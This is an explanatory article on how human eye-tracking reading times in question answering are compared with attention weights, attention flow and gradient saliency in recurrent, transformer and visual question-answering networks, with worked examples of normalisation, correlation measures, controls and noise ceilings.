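# Comparing human reading attention with neural attention weights in question answering

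## What eye trackers record and what attention weights are

A person who reads a passage to answer a question looks longer at some words than at others. An eye tracker, a camera that follows the pupil, can record how long they look at each word. Many neural networks that answer questions contain an attention mechanism, which multiplies each word's contribution by a number called an attention weight, so some words count more than others. Since about 2016, psychologists and computer scientists have compared looking times with attention weights to find out whether, and under what conditions, the words people look at longest are also the ones networks weight most heavily.

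*Real Reading Behavior*, an early study of eye movements by Thibadeau, Just and Carpenter, reprints a magazine text that contains the sentence "If it spins too fast for its mass, any flywheel will fly apart." If the question is what happens to a flywheel that spins too fast, the two lists of numbers might look like this.

| Word | Looking time (ms) | Share of looking time | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
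| If | 0 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| it | 0 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| spins | 220 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| too | 160 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| fast | 220 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| for | 0 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| its | 0 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| mass | 240 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| any | 140 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| flywheel | 340 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| will | 0 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| fly | 280 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| apart | 400 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

These numbers are made up for illustration, but real data have the same form. Dividing each looking time by the total of 2,000 milliseconds gives the gaze distribution, which is each word's share of the looking time. The gaze share and attention weight are similar for "apart", which carries the answer, but differ for "mass". Five words have a looking time of zero, whereas the attention formula gives every word a weight above zero.

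### Fixations, skipping and rereading

When people read, their eyes rest on one spot, usually for a fifth to a quarter of a second, and then jump to another. The pause is called a fixation and the jump is called a saccade. Readers take in text during the fixations. *OneStop* (Berzak, Malmaud and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest collection of eye-movement recordings from native readers of English, which covers 360 people reading Guardian articles. In ordinary reading, the average fixation lasted 192 milliseconds, and 23% of saccades went backwards.

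One recording yields several measures, which can differ a good deal for the same word. Suppose the reader of the flywheel sentence rests on "flywheel" for 200 milliseconds, goes on to "fly", and then returns to "flywheel" for another 140. First-pass reading time, also called gaze duration, is the time spent on a word before the eye first leaves it, here 200 milliseconds. Total fixation duration, also called word reading time, is the sum of all fixations on the word, here 340 milliseconds. The return visit is rereading. Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Human attention during goal-directed reading comprehension relies on task optimization*, count it as the number of separate visits minus one, so the count here is one. If the reader had instead made two fixations of 170 milliseconds on "flywheel" before moving on, both time measures would be 340 milliseconds and the rereading count would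 be zero.

In OneStop, first-pass reading time averaged 218 milliseconds per fixated word, and total fixation duration averaged 307 milliseconds. Readers never fixated 36% of the words. They skipped 55% on the first pass, so roughly a fifth of all words got their first fixation only after the eye had gone past them. Readers may still have read a word they skipped. Kliegl, Olson and Davidson (1982) point out in *Regression analyses as a tool for studying reading processes* that readers skip "the" more often than they skip three-letter verbs, which suggests that they pick up something about a short word before deciding whether to fixate it.

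Software derives these measures from the camera's recording. It first has to identify where each fixation begins and ends, and Hooge, Nuthmann and colleagues (2025) warn in *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 2* that changing the software's settings can alter both the number and length of fixations. The software must also assign each fixation to a word, which is harder when a text runs over several lines, because a small vertical error can put the fixation on the wrong line. Berzak and colleagues used triple spacing between lines for this reason. Two of them then checked 1,296 fixations by hand, and both judged 3.7% to be on the wrong line.

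### What lengthens reading time

Looking times vary widely even when the reader has no question in mind. People look longer at words that are long, rare or hard to predict from the preceding words. Unpredictability is usually measured as surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability given the preceding words, with the probability taken from a language model. Berzak and colleagues used GPT-2 for these probabilities and estimated the effects of length, frequency and surprisal together. Total fixation duration rose by about 13 milliseconds with each additional letter, about 7 with each additional bit of surprisal (a halving of the word's probability in its context) and about 2 with each halving of the word's overall frequency. The corresponding increases in the time before the eye first left the word were only 3.5, 2.3 and 1.1 milliseconds, so much of the extra time on long and surprising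 words comes from later visits.

Long words also tend to be rare, but an experiment can separate the effects of length and rarity. Hooge and colleagues describe one by Keith Rayner and Susan Duffy, whose participants read either "The exhausted student left the plane" or the same sentence with "steward". The two words have the same number of letters, but readers spent longer on "steward", the rarer word.

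Layout and punctuation also affect how long readers look at a word. Zou and colleagues, citing a review by Rayner, list the beginning of a line among the places where fixations run longer. Thibadeau and colleagues found that a full stop added about 73 milliseconds to the looking time on a word, and a comma or other mark about 43, beyond what the word's length and other properties explained. All these influences complicate the comparison with networks. In the example, "flywheel" is the longest word and probably the rarest, and a reader would linger on it whatever the question was.

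### Looking time as a sign of processing

Inferring attention from looking time relies on two assumptions in a theory that Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter published in 1980. The immediacy assumption is that readers interpret each word as soon as they reach it, without waiting for later words to settle its meaning. The eye-mind assumption is that the eye stays on a word for as long as the reader is processing it, and that the reader processes only that word in the meantime. If both hold, looking time measures how much processing each word required. Soliman (2019), in *The conception of comprehension in two eye movement tracking models*, quotes Just and Carpenter's conclusion that from the places where a reader pauses, "it is possible to learn about the comprehension processes themselves".

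Thibadeau and colleagues turned the idea into a computer program built from if-then rules. In each cycle, all the rules whose conditions are met fire simultaneously, and each adds to the interpretation of the text. The program moves to the next word only when no more rules apply to the current one, and the number of cycles spent on a word is the predicted looking time. A special rule lets the program pass quickly over frequent function words such as "the" and "of".

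Just and Carpenter's data came from 14 students reading 15 passages of about 140 words each from *Newsweek* and *Time*. After they averaged looking times over the 14 readers, properties such as a word's number of syllables, frequency and position on the line accounted for 72% of the variance. Kliegl and colleagues objected that averaging inflates this figure, since long words receive more fixations even in a simulation where fixations land partly at random. The comparisons with neural networks need only the weaker premise that a word which gets more looking time has generally received more processing. Sood, Tannert and colleagues (2020), for example, cite Just and Carpenter in *Interpreting Attention Models with Human Visual Attention in Machine Reading Comprehension* for a strong relationship between fixations, attention and comprehension.

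### One weight per word: recurrent readers

A neural network represents each word as a vector, a list of often several hundred numbers. A recurrent network processes the text one word at a time and updates a running vector at each step, so each word's vector also reflects the words before it. A bidirectional version also processes the text from end to beginning. This produces one vector per word, perhaps 200 vectors for a short passage, but the network needs a single summary to compare with the possible answers. Attention is a way to make that summary depend on the question.

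The Stanford Attentive Reader, a recurrent network from 2016, shows how this works. It turns the question into one vector, *q*, and each passage word *i* into a vector *pᵢ*. It then computes a score for every word,

*sᵢ = qᵀWpᵢ*

where *W* is a table of numbers that training adjusts. The score is high when the word's vector fits the question's. A function called softmax converts the scores into weights:

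*αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)*

The summary of the passage is the weighted sum *Σ αᵢpᵢ*, and the network chooses the answer option that fits this summary best.

For three words with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Softmax weights always add up to 1, and none can be zero because the exponential of any finite number is positive. Softmax therefore gives at least a very small weight even to a word that a reader's eye might skip.

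Each word has exactly one attention weight, which depends on the question. This makes the weights convenient to compare with eye-tracking data.

### Self-attention in transformers

The transformer, which Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017, does away with the word-by-word pass and moves information between words by attention alone. A text enters it as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From each token's vector the network computes three new ones, by multiplying it with three tables of learned numbers. The query serves to look for relevant tokens, the key is what other tokens' queries are matched against, and the value holds the information that the token passes on. Stacking the queries, keys and values of all tokens into matrices *Q*, *K* and *V* gives the standard formula:

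*Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V*

The product *QKᵀ* holds one score for every pair of tokens, the dot product of one token's query with the other's key. Dot products tend to grow with *d*, the number of entries in each query and key vector, and large ones would push nearly all the weight onto a single token. Dividing by *√d* counteracts this. Softmax then works along each row, so the weights a token places on all the tokens add up to 1. Multiplying by *V* replaces the token's vector with a weighted sum of values. If *d* is 4 and a token's dot products with three tokens are 4, 2 and 0, dividing by 2 gives scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 as before.

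Such a calculation is called an attention head. A transformer runs several heads in parallel, each with its own learned numbers, and together they form the attention part of a layer. Each layer's output is the next layer's input. Zou and colleagues used versions of three related transformers, BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa, that each have 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 heads per model. For an input of 200 tokens, each head computes 40,000 weights, and all 144 compute 5.76 million. The eye tracker records about 200 looking times for the same text.

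To compare the two, researchers have to select some of these weights or combine them. Zou and colleagues used the CLS token, an artificial token at the start of BERT's input that corresponds to no word. Their input also contains the passage and the question joined to one answer option. The network computes the option's score from the CLS token's vector after the last layer, does the same for the other options, and picks the one with the highest score. Since the answer depends directly on the CLS token alone, they kept only the weights from this token to the passage words. That still leaves 144 weights per word. From the second layer on, a token's vector already contains information from other tokens, so a weight on "apart" in layer 10 is not a weight on that word alone.

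### Encoders, decoders and training

BERT is an encoder model, so every token can draw on the whole text. GPT and Llama are decoder models, in which a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Decoders use the same formula but set the scores for all later tokens to minus infinity, which softmax turns into weights of exactly zero.

A token in a decoder can place weight only on itself and earlier tokens, so when the question follows the passage, no weight between passage words can depend on the question. The comparable human reader is one who learns the question only after reading the passage. Mouratidi and Poesio (2025), who compared BERT with Llama 3.1 in *Comparing Eye-gaze and Transformer Attention Mechanisms in Reading Tasks*, put the task instructions before each sentence. Every later token can also place weight on the first token, while hardly any can place weight on the last,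 so the beginning of a text may receive a large share of the attention for reasons unrelated to its meaning. *Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?* (2026), which compares text-only language models with models that also handle images, reports differences between attention distributions after removing this initial weight.

The weights also depend on how much training the model has had. Pretraining teaches a transformer to predict words from their context in large collections of text. An encoder typically learns to fill in hidden words, and a decoder to predict the next one. The three models Zou and colleagues studied were pretrained on books and the English Wikipedia. Fine-tuning is further training on a particular task, here usually question answering. It changes the numbers used to compute queries and keys, so the same passage can yield different attention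 weights before and after fine-tuning. Zou and colleagues examined models before and after fine-tuning, as well as untrained networks with random numbers. Mouratidi and Poesio did not fine-tune their models because they wanted to measure the alignment already present after pretraining.

### The questions

How much of a text matters for an answer depends heavily on the form of the question. Multiple choice is common. Zou and colleagues used questions from English exams for Chinese high school students, and showed participants the question, then the passage, then four options. Sood and colleagues used summaries of film plots with five options. The OneStop questions have four options, and for each question annotators marked the critical span, the stretch of text that a reader needs for the answer. These spans average 32 words, in paragraphs of about 100 to 120 words. Half of the OneStop participants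 saw the question before the paragraph, and half saw it only afterwards. Those who saw it first spent about 23 minutes on the articles, compared with 29 minutes for the others.

In experiments with news articles, the answer is often a named entity in the article, such as a person, place or organisation. A reader can find many of these answers by looking for words from the question. This approach mostly fails on the exam questions. When Zou and colleagues had a simple program choose the option whose words best matched the passage, it was right 25.6% of the time, about the same as guessing among four options.

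In other experiments, participants read a web passage and judge how well it answers a question, or decide whether a sentence states a given relation between two things, rather than choosing from a list of answers. When the question is about an image, regions of the image replace words, and the human record and the network's weights are both maps over the image.

### Why researchers compare them

One reason to compare human attention with attention weights is to interpret the networks. Attention weights are easy to extract and display as highlighted words, and Sood and colleagues value them as a way to "peek" inside a model that is otherwise hard to inspect. But researchers need something to check the highlighted words against. As Zou and colleagues note, there is no agreed standard for how much each word contributes to a task, and several researchers have used human reading time as a substitute.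 Mouratidi and Poesio place their work partly in this effort to explain artificial models in human terms.

The other motive comes from the psychology of reading. Models such as E-Z Reader predict eye movements from the properties of words, mostly in single sentences, and few models account for how a reader's goal changes those movements. A network trained to answer questions, without any eye-tracking data, suggests a possible explanation: people may distribute their attention in the way that serves the task. Zou and colleagues tested this idea. If the network had failed to predict reading times, they would have counted that against it as a model of human readers, even if it answered every question correctly. Someone who only wants to know how the network works could treat the same failure as a finding.

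## Turning gaze and attention into comparable numbers

Researchers compare a reader's fixations with a transformer's attention weights by reducing both to one number per word of the same text. This requires about six decisions, some of which change the result a great deal.

Suppose two people read "The museum opened in 1974" to find out when the museum opened.

### From fixations to gaze shares

Software draws an invisible box around each word and assigns every fixation to the box it falls in. The table below gives total fixation durations, though first-pass reading times or rereading counts would also work. *Eye Gaze and Self-attention* (Bensemann, Peng and colleagues, 2022) used total duration because it was the only measure that all six of its datasets contained.

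| Word | Reader 1 (ms) | Share | Reader 2 (ms) | Share | Mean share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 200 | 0.10 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| museum | 600 | 0.30 | 200 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| opened | 400 | 0.20 | 200 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| in | 200 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| 1974 | 600 | 0.30 | 500 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The next two steps are to normalise each reader's times and then average over readers. Wu, Bolliger and colleagues (2024), in *An Eye Opener Regarding Task-Based Text Gradient Saliency*, write them as

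*dⱼᵣ = tⱼᵣ / Σₖ tₖᵣ* and *hⱼ = Σᵣ dⱼᵣ / R*

where *tⱼᵣ* is the time reader *r* spends on word *j*, *R* is the number of readers and *hⱼ* is the word's final gaze share. The order matters. Adding up the raw milliseconds first would give "1974" a share of 1,100/3,000, or 0.37, because the slower reader would count twice as much as the faster one.

Averaging the data across readers reduces noise and raises the correlation with a network. Wu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.61 between BERT's word-importance scores and the mean of their readers. When they compared the scores with each reader separately, the average correlation was 0.41.

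A low correlation can also reflect who the readers were. In *Every word counts*, Brandl and Hollenstein (2022) compared the gaze of individual readers of 13 languages with first-layer attention in multilingual BERT, and found that people who skipped more words matched the model less well. For people reading their native language, the correlation between skipping rate and this match was −0.41. They attribute this to early-layer attention in BERT being spread broadly over the text, which fits someone who looks at nearly every word. Skilled readers skip more, and among people reading English as a second language, those with better vocabulary scores matched the model less well.

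### From attention tables to word weights

A recurrent network like the Stanford Attentive Reader already has one weight per word. With a transformer, researchers have to choose a layer, decide how to combine the heads, and pick the token whose query produces the weights.

The choice of layer matters because the vectors mix from one layer to the next, and the weights can lose their pattern. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, found nearly uniform weights above the third layer of a six-layer transformer. Many researchers average the heads within a layer. Zou and colleagues used only the CLS token as the query, while Bensemann and colleagues averaged over all query tokens, which gives the mean weight that each token receives. Averaging the weights each token assigns, rather than those it receives, is an easy mistake. It would give every one of *n* tokens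 exactly 1/*n*, because the weights a token assigns sum to 1.

Many words consist of several tokens, so researchers combine the token weights into one number per word by taking their sum, mean or maximum. They also drop the weights on everything outside the passage, including the artificial tokens, the question and the answer option, and divide the remaining weights by their sum. BERT often places much of its weight on the token that marks the end of a text segment, although Wu and colleagues note that altering that weight leaves the output unchanged. If the dropped tokens hold 0.60 of the total, a passage word's weight rises from 0.10 to 0.25. The rescaled weights no longer show how much weight the network put on artificial tokens.

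The shares can sum to 1 over each sentence or over the whole passage. Sood and colleagues normalised over the whole document, arguing that a reader needs all of it to answer. This is a strong argument for question answering, because a reader may spend ten seconds on the sentence with the answer and one second on the next, and normalising by sentence erases that difference.

Normalising by sentence causes another problem if researchers pool the words of all sentences into one correlation. The average share is 0.25 in a four-word sentence and 0.05 in a twenty-word sentence, for both readers and networks. The two sets of numbers will therefore correlate even if they disagree within every sentence. Bensemann and colleagues pooled words this way. They removed one-word sentences, where both shares are always 1, because these inflated the result, but other short sentences still inflate it to a lesser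 degree. When they normalised by paragraph instead, many of their correlations became much weaker.

Computing the correlation within each sentence and then averaging avoids the problem, and the choice of method can make a large difference. Two of these groups compared the first layer of multilingual BERT with the same collection of recordings of people reading an Agatha Christie novel in English. Bensemann and colleagues averaged across readers, pooled the words and got a correlation of 0.75. Brandl and Hollenstein computed a correlation for each reader and each sentence and got 0.26. The groups also used somewhat different subsets of the readers, but that is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

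### Why summing favours long words

A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, keeps common words whole and splits many long or rare ones. For example, "The palaeontologist examined it" becomes seven tokens if the tokenizer cuts "palaeontologist" into four pieces and leaves the other words whole. A network that attends equally to all seven tokens gives each a weight of 1/7, or about 0.14.

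| Word | Tokens | Sum | Mean, renormalised | Gaze share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| palaeontologist | 4 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| examined | 1 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| it | 1 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.07 |

The summed weights have a Pearson correlation of 0.88 with the invented gaze shares in the last column, even though the network gives every token the same weight. Taking the mean or the maximum instead removes this effect, because every word then gets 0.25.

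Zou and colleagues, who summed the weights, acknowledge that this may contribute to the similarity they found. Summing is still defensible because the four pieces together supply 57% of what the network mixes into its summary, and the total looking time on a long word is also a sum over several fixations. The mean measures attention per piece instead. Whichever they choose, researchers need to check how much of the agreement word length could produce on its own.

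### Attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema proposed attention flow to trace the weights of deep layers back to the input words. It treats the transformer as a network of pipes, with a junction for every token in every layer. A pipe runs from each junction to every junction one layer below, and its capacity is the attention weight between the two tokens.

A flow assigns an amount to each pipe so that no pipe carries more than its capacity and, at every junction between the source and the destination, the amount leaving equals the amount arriving. *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (2022) defines the value of a flow as the total amount that travels from the source to the destination. A word's score is the largest possible value of a flow from the chosen top-layer token to that word.

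The first step is to correct the attention weights for the residual connection, through which a transformer layer adds the output of attention to each token's old vector. Abnar and Zuidema do this by replacing *W*, the table of weights averaged over heads, with *0.5W + 0.5I*, where *I* represents each token passing on its own vector unchanged.

Here is a two-layer, three-token example after that correction. The first row holds the capacities from the top CLS token to the middle layer, and the other rows hold the capacities from the middle layer to the input.

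| From | to CLS | to "museum" | to "1974" |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLS, top | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| CLS, middle | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| "museum", middle | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| "1974", middle | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Three routes lead from the top CLS token to the input word "1974", and each can carry only as much as the smallest attention weight along it. The route through the middle CLS token carries 0.3, the one through "museum" 0.2, and the one through "1974" 0.1, so the maximum flow is 0.6. The same calculation for "museum" gives 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.5. In the top layer alone, "museum" had three times the weight of "1974". Flow ranks "1974" higher because the CLS token had already attended strongly to it one layer earlier.

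Abnar and Zuidema also describe a simpler method, attention rollout, which multiplies the weights along each route and adds up the products. It gives 0.31 for "1974" and 0.29 for "museum".

To test whether rollout or flow improves on raw weights, they trained a small transformer to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the answer depends on "key". They replaced each word in turn with an unknown-word marker, measured how much the prediction changed, and correlated these changes with each method's scores. The correlation was 0.29 for raw weights in the last layer, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. The advantage almost disappeared in a larger model that judged the sentiment of film reviews. There they correlated the scores with gradients instead, and the correlation was 0.09 for raw weights and 0.14 for flow.

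The number of steps needed to compute attention flow can grow with the fourth power of the text length, so doubling the length may require sixteen times as many steps. In decoder models, attention flow is biased towards the first tokens, as raw weights are, and Abnar and Zuidema advise correcting for this bias before applying the method.

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025) point out in *Generalized Attention Flow* that the size of a maximum flow is always unique, but the route often is not. This creates a further difficulty when a program saves time by sending one flow to all the input words at once and scoring each word by the amount that reaches it. In the example, 0.6 arrives at the middle CLS token. All of it could continue to the input CLS token, or it could split, with 0.2 going there, 0.1 to "museum" and 0.3 to "1974". Both are maximum flows, yet they score "1974" differently. Azarkhalili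 and Libbrecht add a penalty for pipes that run close to full or empty, which leaves a single solution.

### Gradient saliency

Gradient saliency does without attention weights. It measures how much the network's score for an answer would change if a word's input vector changed slightly. If *f* is the score for the correct answer before softmax and *xⱼ* is the vector of token *j*, the gradient is

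*gⱼ = ∂f / ∂xⱼ*

The gradient is a list with one number for each entry of the vector, and its norm reduces that list to a single score. Wu and colleagues add up the absolute values (the L1 norm), so a gradient of 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1 gives 0.8. The more familiar Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of squares, gives 0.55. They then add up the scores for the pieces of each word and divide by the total for the sentence.

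The result depends on which output the gradient is taken of. Morger, Brandl and colleagues (2022), in *A Cross-lingual Comparison of Human and Model Relative Word Importance*, hid one word at a time, had BERT fill it in, and measured how sensitive the correct word's score was to each of the other words. Wu and colleagues object that people see the whole sentence and read it for a purpose, so they instead used the gradient of the model's answer on the same task the readers did.

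Because the norm discards the signs, a word that counts against the correct answer can score as highly as one that supports it. The gradient also describes only the effect of very small changes, so deleting the word might have a different effect.

### Three ways to measure agreement

Once people and network each have one share per word, a single number can express how well they agree. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which Sood and colleagues used, measures how far the network's distribution *m* is from the human distribution *h*:

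*KL(h‖m) = Σⱼ hⱼ log(hⱼ / mⱼ)*

It is zero if the two are identical and has no upper limit. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Pearson correlation measures how closely the points lie to a straight line when one share is plotted against the other:

*r = Σⱼ (hⱼ − h̄)(mⱼ − m̄) / √(Σⱼ (hⱼ − h̄)² · Σⱼ (mⱼ − m̄)²)*

where *h̄* and *m̄* are the averages. Spearman correlation is the same calculation on ranks. If no two words tie, it simplifies to *1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))*, where *d* is the difference between a word's two ranks and *n* the number of words. Both correlations run from −1 to 1.

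Two invented models, B and C, answer the question about the museum.

| | Gaze share | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| museum | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| opened | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| in | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| 1974 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.84 |
| **Spearman** | | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| **Pearson** | | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| **KL (nats)** | | 0.13 | 0.51 |

C scores better on Spearman correlation, but B scores better on Pearson correlation and KL divergence (lower is better). C ranks all five words in the same order as the readers. B swaps "The" and "in", which gives it a Spearman correlation of 1 − 12/120 = 0.90. But C puts 0.84 of its weight on "1974" and only 0.06 on "museum", where the readers spent a quarter of their time. "Museum" adds 0.25 × log(0.25/0.06) = 0.36 to C's divergence.

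Spearman correlation ignores the size of the differences. C would still score 1.00 if its weight on "1974" were barely above its next-highest weight. Skipped words also cause problems, because they all have a share of zero and tie for last place. Pearson correlation ignores overall scale. B scores 0.97 even though its weights differ from the average of 0.20 by at most 0.04, while the readers' shares differ from it by up to 0.20. Pearson is also sensitive to single extreme values, such as C's weight on "1974".

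KL divergence accounts for absolute sizes, but its values are hard to judge by themselves. A network that gave every word 0.20, whatever the question, would score 0.19 here, far better than C. Reversing the direction of the comparison also changes the values, and KL(m‖h) is 0.16 for B and 0.42 for C. KL(h‖m) becomes infinite if the network gives zero weight to a word that people looked at. Softmax prevents this unless a decoder hides the word. None of the three measures reflects reading order, so a person who went straight to "1974" and one who reached it last could have the same shares.

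Such disagreements also occur in real data. Morger and colleagues found that gradient saliency had a strong Spearman correlation with reading times in four languages, yet in a linear regression it explained less of the variance in reading times than any attention-based score did. They suggest that the relation is less linear for saliency. The difference may also arise partly because they computed Spearman within sentences but ran the regression on all words together. Brandl, Eberle and colleagues (2022), however, got almost the same results with Spearman as with Pearson in *Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?*. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025), which extends the comparison to people reading chatbot answers, uses the mean Spearman correlation over answers.

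It also helps to check which two quantities a correlation relates. For XLNet, a transformer, Sood and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of −0.16 between the KL divergence on each document and the number of models that answered correctly. Bensemann and colleagues mistakenly cite this figure as the correlation between XLNet's attention and human gaze.

### Regression on many heads

Averaging the heads can hide a match that only a few of them show. Zou and colleagues therefore kept all 144 weights of each word and used linear regression, which predicts a word's reading time as a weighted sum:

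*t̂ⱼ = b₀ + b₁a₁ⱼ + … + b₁₄₄a₁₄₄ⱼ*

Here *a₁ⱼ* is the attention weight of word *j* in the first head, and the coefficients *b* are the values that bring the predictions closest to the measured times. Before fitting, Zou and colleagues subtracted each variable's mean within a passage and divided by its standard deviation in that passage, so that slow and fast passages counted equally.

With 144 adjustable coefficients, a regression will partly fit coincidences in the data, so the researchers use five-fold cross-validation. They split the data into five parts, fit the coefficients on four, predict the fifth, and repeat until they have predicted every part. The score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and measured times.

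In a regression, a head that concentrates on the words people skip is as useful as one that concentrates on the words they study, because its coefficient can be negative. A high score therefore means that the weights contain enough information to predict reading times, even if no head resembles human gaze. This is a weaker finding than a direct match. Zou and colleagues also tested a plain average of the 144 weights, which is a useful check on how much the fitting contributes.

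### Controls

The simplest control is to shuffle the data. Zou and colleagues randomly reassigned the reading times among the words of each passage 500 times and recomputed the score each time. If the real score is higher than all 500 shuffled scores, the probability of such a result by chance is about 1/501, or 0.002. Even a model that used only word length would easily pass this test.

An untrained network is a harder test. Its weights are random and encode nothing about language, but its input still reflects which words occur, their positions and how many tokens each is split into. Wu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.24 between the reading times of people judging film reviews and the saliency scores of an untrained BERT. Pretraining raised it to 0.55, and fine-tuning on the same task raised it to 0.61. Most of the gain therefore came from general knowledge of language rather than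 from the task.

Researchers also need to know how well simple properties of words predict reading time by themselves. Morger and colleagues found that, for people reading German textbook passages, reading time had a correlation of 0.85 with word length and about 0.8 with the best of BERT's scores. Word frequency and surprisal are also needed as baselines, and they overlap. *Language Models Explain Word Reading Times Better Than Empirical Predictability* (2022) reports that probabilities from language models accounted for 15–36% of the variance in viewing times, compared with 7–19% for predictability scores obtained from people, but also that the model probabilities correlated strongly with word frequency. Researchers who control for only one of the two may mistake an effect of the other for an effect of attention.

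Position matters because people often read the beginning of a passage more carefully, and some networks give the first tokens more weight for technical reasons. Zou and colleagues included the line, the paragraph and the horizontal position on the screen.

One way to apply these baselines is to predict reading times from them first and then test whether attention explains the rest. However, Zou and colleagues note that the words relevant to a question tend to be long content words, so subtracting the effect of length may also subtract some of the effect of the question. Comparing how people read the same passage with and without the question in mind avoids this, since the words stay the same.

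### The noise ceiling

Even a perfect model of reading could not reach a correlation of 1 with a particular person's gaze, because people differ and their eyes do not land in the same places twice. The noise ceiling estimates the highest possible score. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025), which compares language models with brain scans, calculates it by correlating each participant's responses with the average of the other participants' responses, then averaging the results. The same calculation can be done with gaze shares. Another method is to measure the same person twice on the same material, but *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025) could not use it because no participant saw anything twice. This method is also a problem for reading studies, since someone who already knows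 the answer reads differently.

Dividing a model's score by the ceiling gives the fraction of the possible agreement that the model has reached. With a ceiling of 0.50, a correlation of 0.40 is 80% of the maximum.

Estimating the ceiling requires many readers. In the museum example, the two readers' shares have a Pearson correlation of 0.80 with each other, which would be the ceiling, but Model B's correlations with the same two readers average 0.92. Model B exceeds the ceiling because one reader's shares are a poor estimate of what readers have in common. The ceiling must also match the way the model was scored. A correlation with the average of many readers, such as the 0.61 from Wu and colleagues, needs a higher ceiling than a correlation with individual readers.

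Data from Brandl and colleagues give a rough ceiling for how well a model's attention can correlate with real reading times. The data include 48 sentences that people read both normally and while looking for a particular relation. The averaged reading times from the two conditions had a correlation of 0.72. BERT's attention flow had a correlation of 0.62 with the reading times of people looking for a relation. The true ceiling is probably above 0.72, since the task changed how people read.

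## Questions about images: the first direct comparisons

Some of the earliest comparisons of human and neural attention in question answering used photographs instead of passages. A visual question-answering network receives an image and a question about it, such as "How many players are visible in the image?", and assigns weights to regions of the image. In *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) compared these weights with the regions people needed to see to answer the question.

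### Sharpening a blurred image

Das and colleagues recruited about 800 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker saw a question and a blurred image, and dragged the mouse over the parts of the image that would help answer the question. Those parts gradually became sharp, and the record of where the worker had dragged the mouse served as the human attention map. The dataset, VQA-HAT, has maps for 58,475 training questions and 1,374 validation questions.

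The researchers tried three versions of the task and tested each by asking other people to answer from the partly sharpened images. In the first version, workers did not know the answer and often stopped too early. Someone counting players might sharpen two of them, answer "2" and never uncover the third. The people answering from these images got 75.2% of the questions right. In the second version, workers saw the correct answer and had to sharpen just enough for someone else to answer. This raised accuracy to 78.7%, close to the 80.0% reached with the original photographs. In the third version, workers also saw the sharp original, and accuracy fell to 71.2%, perhaps because it is hard to imagine not having seen a picture.

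Das and colleagues judged the second version the best. Its maps show what a person who already knows the answer thinks another person needs to see. They probably omit much of the searching and checking that eye tracking would record, because a hand moves more slowly than an eye and workers paid by the task have an incentive to sharpen little of the image.

### A spot in the middle beats the networks

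Das and colleagues tested two networks trained only on questions and answers, without human maps. The Stacked Attention Network (SAN) uses the question to weight the image in two steps. The Hierarchical Co-Attention Network (HieCoAtt) produces separate maps from the question's words, its phrases and the whole question. The researchers reduced every map to a 14-by-14 grid and computed the rank correlation between the human and network values.

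| Compared with the human maps | All validation questions | Only maps that avoid the centre |
|---|---|---|
| SAN, two attention layers | 0.249 | 0.038 |
| HieCoAtt, words | 0.246 | 0.062 |
| HieCoAtt, phrases | 0.256 | 0.048 |
| HieCoAtt, whole question | 0.264 | 0.114 |
| Free-viewing model, no question | 0.497 | −0.063 |
| Fixed spot in the centre | 0.458 | |
| Another person's map | 0.623 | |

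The free-viewing model predicts where people look when they view a picture for three seconds with no task. It did not use the question, yet it scored almost twice as high as the best network, mostly because its maps and the human maps both favour the centre of the image. A fixed central spot had a correlation of 0.877 with the model's maps and 0.458 with the human ones, so it also scored higher than every network. Das and colleagues suggest that the question writers had looked at the pictures and tended to ask about prominent objects in the middle.

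To remove this effect, they discarded every human map that correlated positively with the central spot. The free-viewing model's correlation then fell below zero, while HieCoAtt's whole-question map kept a correlation of 0.114. This is some evidence that the network's attention reflected the question, but the remaining human maps all favour areas away from the centre, so a model that favours the centre was almost certain to score poorly. A better test would measure how much a network's attention improves on the central spot's prediction across all the questions.

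HieCoAtt was also more accurate than SAN (62.1% against 58.9%). Das and colleagues took this as a hint that more accurate networks attend more like people, but two networks with such similar correlations aren't enough to establish a trend.

### Fixations behind right and wrong answers

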